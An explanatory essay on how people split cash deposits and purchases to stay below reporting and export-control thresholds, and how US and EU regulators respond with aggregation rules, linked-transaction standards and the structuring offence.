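# Splitting transactions and purchases to stay below a check, and how regulators respond

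## Why checks use thresholds and how splitting gets past them

Splitting means dividing one act into parts so that each part escapes a check that the whole would have triggered. In the United States, for example, a bank must report a cash deposit of more than $10,000 to the government, but several smaller deposits, each looked at separately, would pass without a report. Similarly, an order for a whole uranium enrichment plant would alarm any export authority, but a state can order the parts from different firms. In the late 1980s, Iraq had a secret programme to build gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001), a set of case studies on nuclear procurement, reports that Iraq gave drawings of individual components to four firms in Germany, Britain and Switzerland.

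The bank and the export authority both use threshold-based checks, which require a report, license or review only above a set amount, or only for items that meet a set specification. The weakness of such checks interests people who design oversight of AI systems, because some proposals have humans approve an AI system's plan in steps. A reviewer who sees one step at a time may approve every step of a plan they would have rejected as a whole.

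### Why regulators draw a line at all

The obvious answer to splitting is to drop the threshold and examine everything. US officials came close to this in March 2025, when the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects cash reports, ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. These businesses cash cheques, change currency and send money transfers.

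The Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026) describes how the order affected one San Diego shop, which sued to block it. The shop usually has one person on duty. It had never handled a cash transaction over $10,000, so it had never filed a report. Under the new threshold, at least 99% of its transactions needed one. The owner estimated that each report would take 25 minutes, adding 14 to 17 hours of paperwork a day. That is a plaintiff's estimate, but FinCEN's own figure for non-bank filers without automated systems is 22 to 24 minutes a report. During the one week in which the order bound the shop, it lost 50–60% of the in-store customers to whom the owner explained the rule. Some feared being put on a list of criminals. Others planned to use shops in unaffected ZIP codes, including one five minutes' drive away. In July 2026 the court upheld an injunction against the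 order, partly because FinCEN had probably failed to consider the cost of compliance.

Reports also create work for the agencies that receive them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 167 million currency transaction reports, the reports on cash above $10,000, in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) gives a figure of about 21.5 million for 2025. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of the 2014 to 2023 reports through FinCEN's portal during that period. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Adjusted, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, so the threshold is now about one-seventh of its original value in real terms. GAO calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have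 cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

A report that no one has opened may still be useful, because investigators mostly search the collection for a name or an account number, and nobody knows in advance which reports a search will turn up. In GAO's survey, 91% of agencies called the reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. Still, an estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead, which institutions file when they have some reason to suspect a crime. About two-thirds could have done so with similar efficiency.

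Most of the people in those 167 million reports had done nothing wrong, so the reports raise privacy concerns. The Supreme Court upheld the $10,000 reporting requirement in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but warned in a concurrence, reproduced by FindLaw, that a significant extension of the requirement would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". He wrote that financial transactions "can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs".

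The $200 order raised that concern half a century later. In *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas read the 1974 decision as depending on the fact that banks had to report only "abnormally large transactions in currency", which are rare. A $200 threshold covers most transactions, so the court found that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. This was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, and the Ninth Circuit declined to reach the constitutional question. If the Texas court is right, the check is lawful partly because its threshold is high, and a regulator cannot lower that threshold at will to catch people who split transactions.

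Thresholds are also predictable. A bank clerk can compare a sum with $10,000 without judging the customer, and the customer can know beforehand what the clerk will do. When a rule calls for judgement, banks apply it differently. GAO asked banks at what amount they start recording who is making a cash deposit, in case later deposits the same day bring the total above $10,000. Under the same rules, some banks recorded everyone, some started at about $500, and three large banks recorded nobody below $10,000.

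### Thresholds for goods

Export controls also use thresholds, though these are seldom sums of money. A government cannot sensibly ban the sale of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, because most buyers are ordinary manufacturers and laboratories. It also cannot investigate every shipment of industrial equipment. It therefore publishes a control list of goods, defined by technical specification, that need an export licence.

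*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) is the legal basis for one such list, which applies across the European Union. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*, explains that the list follows internationally agreed controls and includes nuclear materials, facilities and equipment. The list's entries consist of technical definitions and what the Council of the European Union calls control parameters. An exporter compares a measurable property of the product with the figure in the entry, much as the clerk compares a deposit with $10,000.

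The lists need constant updating as the international agreements behind them change, and the European Commission (2025) amended the European list again in November of that year. The European Parliament cites security obligations, transparency and the competitiveness of firms as reasons for regular updates. Transparency and competitiveness are both reasons to make the rules predictable, because a manufacturer who can look up whether a product needs a licence can quote a delivery date.

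A published list omits goods that resemble a listed item but fall short of the specified parameter. It also omits goods that are too common to list, and a weapons plant needs many of these.

### The item and the act

Anyone who applies a threshold assumes that each item they check is a whole transaction. This is usually true, since most $300 money transfers are somebody sending $300 home. Splitting makes the assumption false while keeping each item accurate, so a clerk who carefully checks each deposit will still miss that together they exceed the threshold.

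The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is drafting standards for firms that must check the identity of occasional customers only when a transaction exceeds a set value. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft RTS on criteria for identifying business relationships* (2026) explains that without a duty to identify linked transactions as well, criminals could get around the limit by making a series of smaller payments. US law calls splitting cash transactions in this way structuring. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to the US Government Accountability Office, though these reports are not findings of guilt.

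One way to make splitting harder is to lower the threshold, as FinCEN did at the border. It chose $200 because that figure would cover nearly all the cash transactions that drug cartels might structure. The Texas judge was unimpressed and asked, "For that matter, why not $199? Or $198?" If a report is due on anything above a threshold *T*, a sum *S* can avoid reporting when split into about *S*/*T* parts. Cutting *T* from $10,000 to $200 multiplies the number of parts by fifty, which makes splitting slower and leaves more traces. But people can still split transactions to stay below the new threshold, and the change burdens every honest customer whose transaction falls between the old threshold and the new one.

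Policy has since moved back towards higher thresholds. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), the border order in force since September, starts at $1,000. In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a six-year-old plan to cut the recordkeeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. Commenters had objected to the burden on small institutions and the harm to people sending money abroad, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). In July, Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reported that members of Congress from both parties want to raise the $10,000 threshold. A higher threshold would spare many people a report, but it would also let a given sum avoid one when split into fewer parts. To catch splitting without adding ever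 more burden, a checker has to look at more than one item at a time, and whether that helps depends on what the parts are.

### Parts that add up and parts that do not

In additive splitting, the parts are all the same kind of thing, so the checker can add them up. Cash is the standard example. Functional splitting involves different parts that matter only in combination, like the components of a machine.

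For the additive case there is a general remedy, the aggregation test. Collect all the transactions that share a linking key *k* and fall within a window *W*, add up their values *x*, and act if the total exceeds the threshold *T*:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ > *T*

Suppose a bank must report cash deposits above 1,000 crowns. On Monday, a customer named Ana deposits 400 and then 350 at the north branch, and 300 at the south branch. On Tuesday, she deposits another 500. Each deposit *x* is below the threshold *T* of 1,000, so none requires a report by itself. But the bank groups deposits by customer, the linking key *k*, and adds them up over one business day, the window *W*. Ana's Monday deposits total 1,050, so the bank files a report.

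The answer depends heavily on *k* and *W*. If each branch adds up only its own deposits, so that *k* is the customer at one branch, Monday's totals are 750 and 300, and neither triggers a report. If Ana brings in the 300 on Tuesday instead, the daily totals are 750 and 800, and again neither triggers a report. A window of a week would catch that, but it would also catch Ben, an honest shopkeeper who deposits takings of 250 crowns every weekday and would be reported every Friday for a total of 1,250. A broader key or a longer window catches more split deposits but also reports more honest customers, so whoever writes the rule has to choose how many missed splits and how many needless reports to accept.

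Whatever the choice, the test requires only records and addition. The bank does not have to know where Ana's money came from or what it will buy, because the threshold applies to the total and every crown counts equally toward it.

The same test fails for a machine because the *x* values of its parts have no common unit in which they can be usefully added. An inspector can add up the weights or prices of a pump, a motor and a length of steel tube, but neither total reveals a centrifuge plant, and a dairy might spend the same amount. Lowering *T* does not help, because the problem is with the sum being compared to it.

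A checker could instead test whether one buyer's goods include everything the machine requires. But the checker would need to know the machine and its parts list in advance, and the buyer doesn't have to keep to the list. Iraq's aim, as Albright describes it, was to buy sets of components for 50 centrifuges abroad, along with the industrial equipment to make centrifuges at home and enough sensitive materials and parts for a few thousand more. Much of the shopping was therefore for the means of making parts. The programme also bought training. In 1989, 22 of its members took a course at Interatom, a German firm that also built centrifuge installations. A functional split can include repeated purchases of a single material, which a checker can add up. The total will show that somebody is buying a lot of a certain steel, but not what the steel is for.

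The checker also can't make up for this by recording everything. To show where such reporting might lead, Justice William Douglas remarked in a dissent from the 1974 decision that reports from all the country's bookstores, hardware stores and drugstores would also be useful to the government. A regulator who hoped to find every functional split from purchase records alone would need records nearly that extensive, and an engineer to interpret them.

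Buyers also tend to turn to functional splitting when checks on complete systems succeed. Albright notes that France supplied Israel with a complete reactor and a plutonium separation plant in the 1950s and 1960s. By the 1980s and 1990s, states seeking nuclear weapons had little luck buying complete enrichment or separation plants, so they turned to parts, drawings and materials.

Regulators have tried four responses to splitting. The first is an aggregation rule, which has the checker treat linked transactions as one. This works as long as the parts are measured in the same unit. The second is to make it an offence to divide an act in order to escape a check, even if every part is lawful by itself. The third is a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or learns from the authorities, that the goods are meant for a weapon. The fourth is to pool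 what separate banks, sellers and governments have seen, because a firm that receives the drawing of one component cannot see what the other three firms received.

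## Adding linked payments together

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972, but for the next 15 years US banks had no general duty to add payments together before applying it. Congress had created the reporting system in 1970 through the Currency and Foreign Transactions Reporting Act, now usually called the Bank Secrecy Act. The act required reports to be highly useful to law enforcement and left the details, including the dollar threshold, to the Treasury. In 1987, according to GAO, the Treasury began requiring institutions to add up a day's cash transactions because people were splitting them to avoid reports.

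Anyone who writes an aggregation rule has to decide what links two payments, which of an institution's premises count, the period over which payments are added together, and how much the institution has to know.

The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation requires firms to carry out customer due diligence, which chiefly means finding out who a customer is and verifying it. Firms must do this for anyone who opens an account or otherwise becomes a regular customer, whatever the sums involved. For one-off customers, the duty generally starts at €10,000, whether in one transaction or several linked ones. The threshold is lower for cash (€3,000) and for money transfers by banks and other financial firms (€1,000).

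The regulation defines linked transactions loosely, as those with a similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships, occasional transactions* (2026), published in February, adds a list of criteria to this definition. On 1 October AMLA announced that it had finished the standard and sent it to the European Commission. Some of the February criteria may have changed in the finished version. The standard will enter into force after the Commission adopts it and the EU's Official Journal publishes it, and AMLA proposes that most firms start applying it six months later.

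### Which payments belong together

The US rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), links cash transactions "by or on behalf of any person", so a bank links them both by who is at the counter and by whose money it is. The bank would add together three waiters' deposits of one restaurant's takings, and also one courier's cash deposits for three restaurants. It adds up cash coming in separately from cash going out, so a customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and withdraws $6,000 in the afternoon has not crossed the threshold.

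Transactions are harder to link through couriers, because many couriers are not customers of the bank they visit and the bank has no file on them. A clerk has to take their details on the spot, or somebody has to track them down later. Two banks suggested to GAO that the rule should link transactions only through the person who benefits. That would be simpler, but a bank would have no duty to notice one person depositing cash into a dozen other people's accounts.

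The EU draft also starts by linking payments made or received by the same person. Firms should then consider whether different customers are relatives or business partners, belong to the same corporate group, or seem to be acting together. They should also consider whether customers use the same intermediaries or the same "digital infrastructure", which AMLA says includes things like a shared IP address, device or location. AMLA includes digital traces because some schemes have many payers sending small sums to many recipients, so no single name recurs often enough to reach a threshold.

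Payments can also be linked because they are for the same thing. AMLA's examples are payments on one invoice, order or booking number, including instalments. This can link payments from three strangers who each pay part of the price of one car, though they may have nothing else in common. A related criterion covers a transaction that can go through only after an earlier one has. Another covers loyalty schemes, since a firm that gives discounts for repeat business already tracks returning customers.

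The European rule also leaves more to judgment than the US rule. A US bank that knows Ana made two deposits on Monday must add them. A European firm weighs the criteria as evidence. Two payments that meet one criterion are not automatically linked, and a firm may find a link where no criterion applies. For example, two brothers who each send rent to a different landlord are relatives, but their payments are not linked.

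### Which places count

Under the US rule, a financial institution must treat all its domestic branches as one when it adds transactions together. It must also include any office that holds those branches' records, wherever in the world that office is. Cash machine transactions and some deposits that arrive by armoured car count towards the total, but transactions at foreign branches do not.

The EU draft covers payments made at a firm's different establishments or through its network of agents or distributors. This matters most for money transfer companies, because each agent might otherwise treat the same customer as new. AMLA gives the similar example of a gambler who bets at several shops owned by one operator.

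Neither rule requires a bank to add in what its customer deposited at a competitor. Only institutions that share information could do that.

### How long to keep adding

The US window is one business day. Deposits made at night, at the weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day. If a shop leaves cash in the bank's night safe on Friday and Saturday evenings, then pays in more at the counter on Monday, all of it counts as one Monday deposit.

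For most European firms, the draft specifies only a "short timeframe" that depends on the nature of the business. AMLA is stricter with currency exchange offices, money transfer firms and some crypto services, where national supervisors had reported great difficulty getting firms to identify linked transactions. These firms must at least consider a rolling month, meaning the month before each new payment. Payments on 30 March and 2 April are then counted together, whereas calendar months would put them in separate totals.

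The same firms must also consider how many transactions a customer makes. Three or more within any 12 months suggest that the customer has a continuing relationship with the firm, and customers in such a relationship need due diligence regardless of the amounts. Splitting a sum into more parts makes it harder to catch by comparing each payment with a threshold, but it also brings the customer to the limit on the number of payments sooner.

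### How much the institution has to know

A US institution must add transactions together only if it "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person. When deposits into one business's account total more than $10,000, FinCEN lets a bank tick a box marked "aggregate transactions" instead of naming the people who brought the cash. The bank may do this if it identified none of them, each transaction was below the threshold, and at least one took place at a teller's window.

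The European standard is somewhat more demanding. For several of the criteria, including family ties and acting together, a firm must use the information "available" to it, which AMLA says includes information the firm ought to have. For example, a crypto firm has its customers' IP addresses, a payer's bank must hold the recipient's name under separate EU rules, and a clerk in an exchange office can see that several people have come in together. But the firm does not have to question a customer solely to find links.

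Under both rules, a firm need not identify a one-off customer until linked payments reach the threshold, but it can hardly tell which payments are linked without identifying the customer. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks and brokers, raises this problem with the three-transaction count, since a firm that did not have to identify someone on the first visit may be unable to recognise that person on the third (AFME, 2026). Under AMLA's draft, a firm's procedures for spotting linked transactions could include identifying and verifying the customer. That would work, but it would subject customers below the threshold to the check the threshold was meant to spare them. US banks have the same difficulty with couriers, which helps explain why they differ so much over whose names they record.

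### One set of payments under both rules

An invented case shows how much these choices matter. A money transfer firm has two shops, North and South. Everyone in the table is a first-time customer paying cash to send money abroad. For simplicity, one dollar equals one euro.

| Date | Sender | Shop | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Otto | North | 6,000 | A car dealer |
| 1 March | Otto | South | 5,000 | The same dealer |
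| 10 March | Mira | North | 600 | Leo |
| 24 March | Mira | South | 600 | Leo |
| 25 March | Pavel, Mira's brother | North | 500 | Leo |
| 5 April | Mira | North | 300 | Leo |

Otto's two payments total $11,000 in one day across two branches. If the firm is in the United States and knows that both payments were his, it files one currency transaction report. The other payments in the table don't lead to a report because they fall on different days and the largest is $600.

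If the firm is in the EU, it must identify Otto at his first payment, which alone is over the €1,000 threshold for money transfers. Mira's first payment is under the threshold, but her second brings her total for the month to €1,200, so the firm must identify her too.

Pavel is a different customer and has sent only €500, but his payment has the same recipient as Mira's, and the firm has Leo's name on record. The firm therefore has good reason to treat all three payments as linked and to identify Pavel too, even if it doesn't know that he is Mira's brother.

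On 5 April, the rolling month reaches back to early March and gives a total of €2,000, whereas a calendar-month total would have restarted from zero on 1 April. The transfer is also Mira's third within a year, so the firm has to consider whether she is now a regular customer.

The one-day window explains most of the difference. Even with the US threshold cut to $1,000, as in the current border order, a firm that added up only one day's payments at a time would file nothing on Mira. Otto's report goes into a government database that hundreds of agencies can search, while Mira's identity check stays with the firm unless something about it looks suspicious. A low threshold is easier to justify when crossing it has milder consequences. But if Leo is Mira and Pavel's elderly father, the European rule has put two honest people through a check for supporting him.

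### How useful the added-up reports are

Many of the financial institutions GAO interviewed said aggregation was one of the main difficulties in filing currency transaction reports. Some had trouble with businesses that have several locations, and others with people who own several businesses under different trading names. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the requirements, and FinCEN agreed. Congress had already ordered a review of the reporting rules, due by January 2022, but FinCEN had not finished it when GAO reported nearly three years later.

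Investigators also complained about large aggregated reports. The form has room for up to 999 people, and one large bank told GAO that it had come across reports with more than 750, which it splits by region. Officials at some federal agencies, and at over half of the state and local agencies interviewed, found such large reports hard to review and not necessarily useful. The federal customs service and a federal organised crime task force said the reports may combine unrelated transactions, which makes it difficult to trace the money.

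Law enforcement agencies leave most reports unopened, but they open those that name the most parties far more often than the rest. In fiscal year 2023 they accessed 2.3% of the reports that named one to five parties, 4.3% of those with six to 50, and 52.4% of those with more than 50. GAO warns against concluding that longer reports are more useful, since investigators search by name and a report with more names will match more searches.

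A rough calculation suggests that this could explain the whole pattern. Suppose that each name has a 0.7% chance of matching somebody's search in a given year. The chance that a report with *n* names matches at least one search is then 1 − 0.993ⁿ. That is about 2% for three names, 4% for six and 50% for a hundred, which is close to what GAO found, without any assumption about the quality of the reports. Some officials told GAO that the long reports often produce false matches.

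Access is a poor measure of use. Investigators can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them. They can also read the important fields on the search results page without opening a report, and the portal will record nothing.

Figures from IRS Criminal Investigation, the division that pursues tax crime and money laundering, look much better for aggregation (IRS, 2026). The main subject appeared in at least one currency transaction report in 66.8% of the investigations the division opened in fiscal year 2025. Of the investigations where the subject appeared in a report, 89.1% had at least one aggregated report on the subject, meaning that an institution had combined several cash transactions from a single day. These figures imply that about 60% of all the division's new investigations had a main subject with an aggregated report.

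The IRS and GAO figures are compatible. GAO measured the share of all reports that anyone had opened, while the IRS measured the share of its investigations that had a report attached. There are millions of reports for every thousand investigations, so nearly all the reports can go unread even if most investigations have one attached.

The 89.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The IRS does not give the share of all reports that are aggregated, so nobody can tell whether suspects have more aggregated reports than other people who handle a lot of cash. If only one report in five were aggregated, a person with ten reports would still have an 89% chance of at least one aggregated report. The figure also does not show that the reports contributed to the investigations.

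The division's statistics suggest that aggregated reports seldom start an investigation. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7% of the year's investigations originated from a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Of these, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency transaction report, so currency transaction reports started about 1% of all investigations. Investigators more often use aggregated reports to look up a name they already have.

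Neither set of figures measures the effect on people who change their behaviour because of the rule. Officials at many agencies told GAO that criminals know about currency transaction reports and go out of their way to avoid them, which makes the criminals easier to catch by other means. Institutions report suspected splitting separately, and agencies opened those reports through the portal more than 450,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2022. If the officials are right, adding payments together is useful partly because it leads people to make clumsy attempts to stay under the total, a benefit that statistics on currency transaction reports will not show.

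### Moving the threshold or widening the window

The most cash that a person can move without triggering an aggregation rule is roughly the threshold *T* in each window *W*. The rule therefore limits a rate, *T*/*W*. For US cash reports the limit is $10,000 per business day. For one-off customers of European money transfer firms it would be about €1,000 a month. (US institutions must still report what looks like deliberate splitting, even when the daily total is under $10,000.)

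A regulator who wants to lower this rate can reduce *T* or lengthen *W*. Cutting the threshold from $10,000 to $200 a day lowers the rate as much as keeping the threshold at $10,000 and adding up payments over 50 business days. But the two changes affect different people. Suppose a woman sends her son $300 once, and a shopkeeper pays in $250 of takings every business day. With a threshold of $200 a day, the institution reports the woman once and the shopkeeper every business day. With a threshold of $10,000 over 50 business days, it never reports the woman, and the shopkeeper's total exceeds the threshold on the 41st day.

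A longer window therefore burdens regular customers but not occasional ones. It also requires the institution to keep a record of each small payment for 50 days and match it with the others, even though most customers will never come near the threshold.

US policy has mostly concerned *T*, as with the border orders and the abandoned $250 plan for cross-border transfers. A bill in Congress would raise the threshold for currency transaction reports to $30,000, less than half of GAO's inflation-adjusted figure. With the window still at one day, the bill would triple the cash a customer could move unreported.

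The IRS published its figures during this debate and, in a heading, called the current thresholds a key indicator of financial crime. In 46% of the investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a report for less than $20,000. Among the reports used in investigations, the median was $12,000 for cash paid in and $12,543 for cash taken out. A $20,000 threshold would have removed many of the reports that investigators had.

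It is less clear how many investigations would have suffered. Some of those subjects must also have had reports above $20,000, so the 46% is an upper limit on the share of investigations that would have been left without any reports. The medians are not very informative either, because small cash transactions are more common than large ones, so most reports will be for sums a little above any threshold. Most of the agencies in GAO's survey could also have managed with suspicious activity reports. A better test would be to take closed cases, delete the reports below a proposed threshold and see which cases an investigator could still have made, but neither the IRS nor GAO has published such a test.

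Exempting customers whom the bank knows well also spares the shopkeeper without changing *T* or *W*. Congress ordered such exemptions in 1994, and they took effect in 1997 and 1998, but banks have made little use of them. The simpler kind is for other banks, government bodies and companies on the major stock exchanges. About 6,000 companies are listed on the two largest US exchanges, while GAO counted nearly 11 million business customers in the reports for fiscal year 2023. Other businesses can qualify only if no more than half of their revenue comes from certain activities, such as transmitting money or selling cars. A bank must calculate that share for each customer and review it every year.

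Large and regional banks told GAO that filing reports was cheaper and less risky than applying for exemptions. As a result, grocers and petrol stations remain among the most frequently reported businesses, though investigators open reports on them less often than average. Officials from the Secret Service and two other investigative agencies said they would support exempting more of these low-risk businesses.

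### The dispute over the European draft

AMLA had the power to lower thresholds for risky sectors but chose not to. According to its draft, lower thresholds would have imposed immediate and significant costs on firms, and no conclusive evidence showed that they were necessary. AMLA focused instead on the time window and the keys for linking payments, and the banks object to both.

The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) complains that several linking criteria are too broad or too poorly defined, and predicts excessive false positives and possible conflicts with data protection law. The Luxembourg Bankers' Association (ABBL, 2026) wants links to rest on meaningful connections between transactions rather than purely technical ones. GDF, a trade body for crypto firms, broadly supports the draft.

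AFME has the most detailed objections to the linking criteria. It supports the aim of a common list but finds "digital infrastructure" unclear, since the phrase could cover everyone who uses the same banking app. AMLA's examples of a shared IP address, device or location partly address this, because they are much narrower than an app. They could still link unrelated people, since students in one hall of residence may share an IP address and everybody in a shopping centre shares a location.

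AFME is also worried about the phrase "information available". A large bank holds enormous amounts of data across different systems and countries, and a supervisor could claim after the event that a link had been available somewhere in it. AFME would limit the duty to information reasonably available in the normal course of business. A bank that keeps its records in separate systems would then be held less responsible for missing a link. AMLA's wording would give the bank a reason to connect those systems, which is expensive and would give it a fuller picture of all its customers, including honest ones.

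AFME also complains that firms must "at least take into account" the listed criteria without being told how much weight to give each one or what to do when they conflict. Two firms could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same payments. Yet the banks also want AMLA to treat the criteria as indicators of risk, not automatic triggers, which requires firms to use their judgement. It is hard to see how AMLA could fully satisfy both requests, though the worked examples AFME asks for would help.

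AMLA's draft is a compromise, with general criteria for all sectors and a fixed window for those that had the most trouble. AMLA considered issuing only general principles, but supervisors had found that firms in some sectors were already identifying linked transactions in different ways, and criminals could take their business to countries with looser interpretations. It rejected detailed rules for each sector because they would be complicated and costly, and because highly prescriptive rules could make circumvention easier.

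No one knows how many honest customers the rolling month would catch. AMLA's cost-benefit assessment gives no estimate, because the figures did not exist and AMLA judged that collecting them would burden firms disproportionately. The banks' warning about false positives is a prediction, and AMLA relied on supervisors' experience when it judged the costs proportionate. Firms could resolve much of this uncertainty by applying the criteria to a few months of past payments and counting the resulting links.

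## Making deliberate splitting an offence

Because US banks add up cash one business day at a time, a customer can deposit $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Tuesday without the bank filing a currency transaction report. Any fixed window leaves a similar gap. Congress responded by making it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid a report. The crime depends on why the customer split the money, so it applies no matter how many days the deposits are spread over.

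### The law before and after 1986

Until 1986 no federal law mentioned splitting, so prosecutors relied on two general laws, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes. One punishes anyone who conceals a material fact from a federal agency "by any trick, scheme, or device". The other punishes anyone who deliberately brings about a crime through somebody else's actions. Prosecutors argued that a customer who split a deposit had hidden the deposit from the Treasury and caused the bank not to file a report.

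Only the bank had a duty to report. The 1970 act allowed the Treasury to require reports from customers too, but the Treasury chose not to. Defendants could therefore argue that they had hidden nothing they were obliged to reveal. The Eleventh Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, rejected this argument in 1983. The defendant had spent about $185,200 in cash on some 21 cashier's cheques (cheques that a bank draws on itself). Each was for less than $10,000, and he had used several names, some of them false. But in three cases in 1985 and 1986, one of them in the Eleventh Circuit, appeals courts refused to punish splitting. Some judges found that customers had no duty to avoid it, and others found that the general laws covered only certain forms of it.

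Congress explicitly outlawed deliberate splitting in October 1986 with section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The section prohibits causing a bank to omit a cash report, or to file a materially false one, in order to evade the reporting rules. It also prohibits "structuring" a transaction for that purpose, trying to, or helping someone else to. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

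According to *Appendix G* of the FFIEC manual that federal bank examiners use, federal regulations define structuring to cover cash transactions "in any amount", at one or more institutions and "on one or more days", if their purpose is to evade the report. Transactions can therefore count as structuring even if they total no more than $10,000 at any bank on any single day.

The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a person who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days. That person commits the offence if they do this to stop the banks from reporting, but not if they have any other reason. Splitting $2,000 into four parts is not an offence either, because a bank would not have had to report the whole sum.

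The offence has the same threshold *T* as the aggregation test but no window *W*, and its linking key *k* is the customer's purpose. Deposits at five banks over three weeks can therefore be one offence, even though no bank had a duty to add them together. The offence also covers local reporting orders, so splitting a sum to stay below $1,000 can be a crime at the Mexican border.

### Ratzlaf's gambling debt

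On 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a Nevada casino, and the casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with a shopping bag full of cash and told the staff he did not want a written report. An official explained that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque for the whole debt without reporting it. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks.

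The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. He went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500 each, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, but cancelled when staff said this would require a report. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more cheques, and the couple bought another five themselves.

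Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports. He argued that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting it was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove this, and the jury convicted him. The government never alleged that the cash came from crime.

In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. Section 5324 prohibited structuring, but a separate section set the penalty and applied only to a person "willfully violating" the rules. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that structuring already requires an intent to evade a report. She reasoned that "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that intent, and that judges should be slow to ignore a word that defines a crime. Appeals courts had also read "willfully" to require a purpose to disobey the law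 when they applied it to related reporting duties. Ginsburg concluded that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful.

The government had argued that ordinary people have no innocent reason to split cash transactions. Ginsburg gave several counterexamples. To reduce the risk of a tax audit, a small trader might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Splitting was also legal in other contexts. In 1873 the Court had said that a man could pay a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty. Ginsburg also noted that in 1988 the Treasury proposed making banks tell cash customers about the new offence, then withdrew the proposal the following year.

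Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, relied on the ordinary rule that ignorance of the law is no defence. He argued that "willfully" usually means that people know what they are doing, not that they know it is illegal, and that anyone guilty of structuring knows the government regulates large cash transactions and can hardly claim to have had no warning. He also rejected the comparison with tax. Taxpayers are expected to arrange their affairs around the law's limits, but people who evade a cash report deprive the government of all the information the report was meant to provide. He noted that nine other appeals courts had agreed with the one that upheld Ratzlaf's conviction, and he predicted that most prosecutions for structuring would become difficult or impossible.

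According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, the ruling forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, because agents had generally not collected evidence that the defendants knew the law. Courts also applied the decision to past convictions, and many prisoners and former defendants filed petitions.

Still, Ginsburg had said that juries could infer knowledge of the law from conduct, and sometimes they did. In *United States v. Simon* (1996), a stockbroker had split more than $130,000 into 14 deposits over about a week, and the Second Circuit upheld his conviction even under the Ratzlaf standard. But in *United States v. Ismail*, another appeals court found too little evidence that two of the defendants had acted willfully.

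Congress removed the willfulness requirement from structuring cases in September 1994, eight months after the ruling. The speed of the change suggests that Blackmun understood Congress better than the majority did. But Congress did not address Ginsburg's examples. On the government's reading, now the law, the trader who deposits $9,500 twice a week to avoid an audit commits a crime even if she has never heard of the offence.

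### How prosecutors prove a purpose

A prosecutor must now prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew about the reporting requirement, and intended to evade it, according to *Testimony of John P. Cronan* (2018), which Cronan gave to Congress as acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The prosecutor does not have to show that the money came from crime.

A defendant's reason for avoiding a report makes no difference. The defendant in *United States v. Beidler*, reproduced by OpenJurist, testified that he had divided cash into smaller deposits to avoid a report because he was worried about small-town gossip, and that he had not known splitting was illegal. Today his admission that he was avoiding a report would be enough to convict him, and neither his worry about gossip nor his ignorance of the law would be a defence.

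Few defendants are so candid, and courts let juries infer knowledge and intent from conduct. In the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. William Macpherson* (2005), the defendant had divided a quarter of a million dollars into 32 cash transactions, each below $10,000. The trial judge threw out the jury's guilty verdict for lack of evidence of his knowledge and intent. The appeals court restored it, ruling that a pattern of structured transactions may be enough by itself. In a later case that FindLaw reproduces, one judge drew the same inference from 34 withdrawals totalling more than $200,000. The judge also found it significant that the accounts had no history of similar activity and that the defendant had recently opened two new ones.

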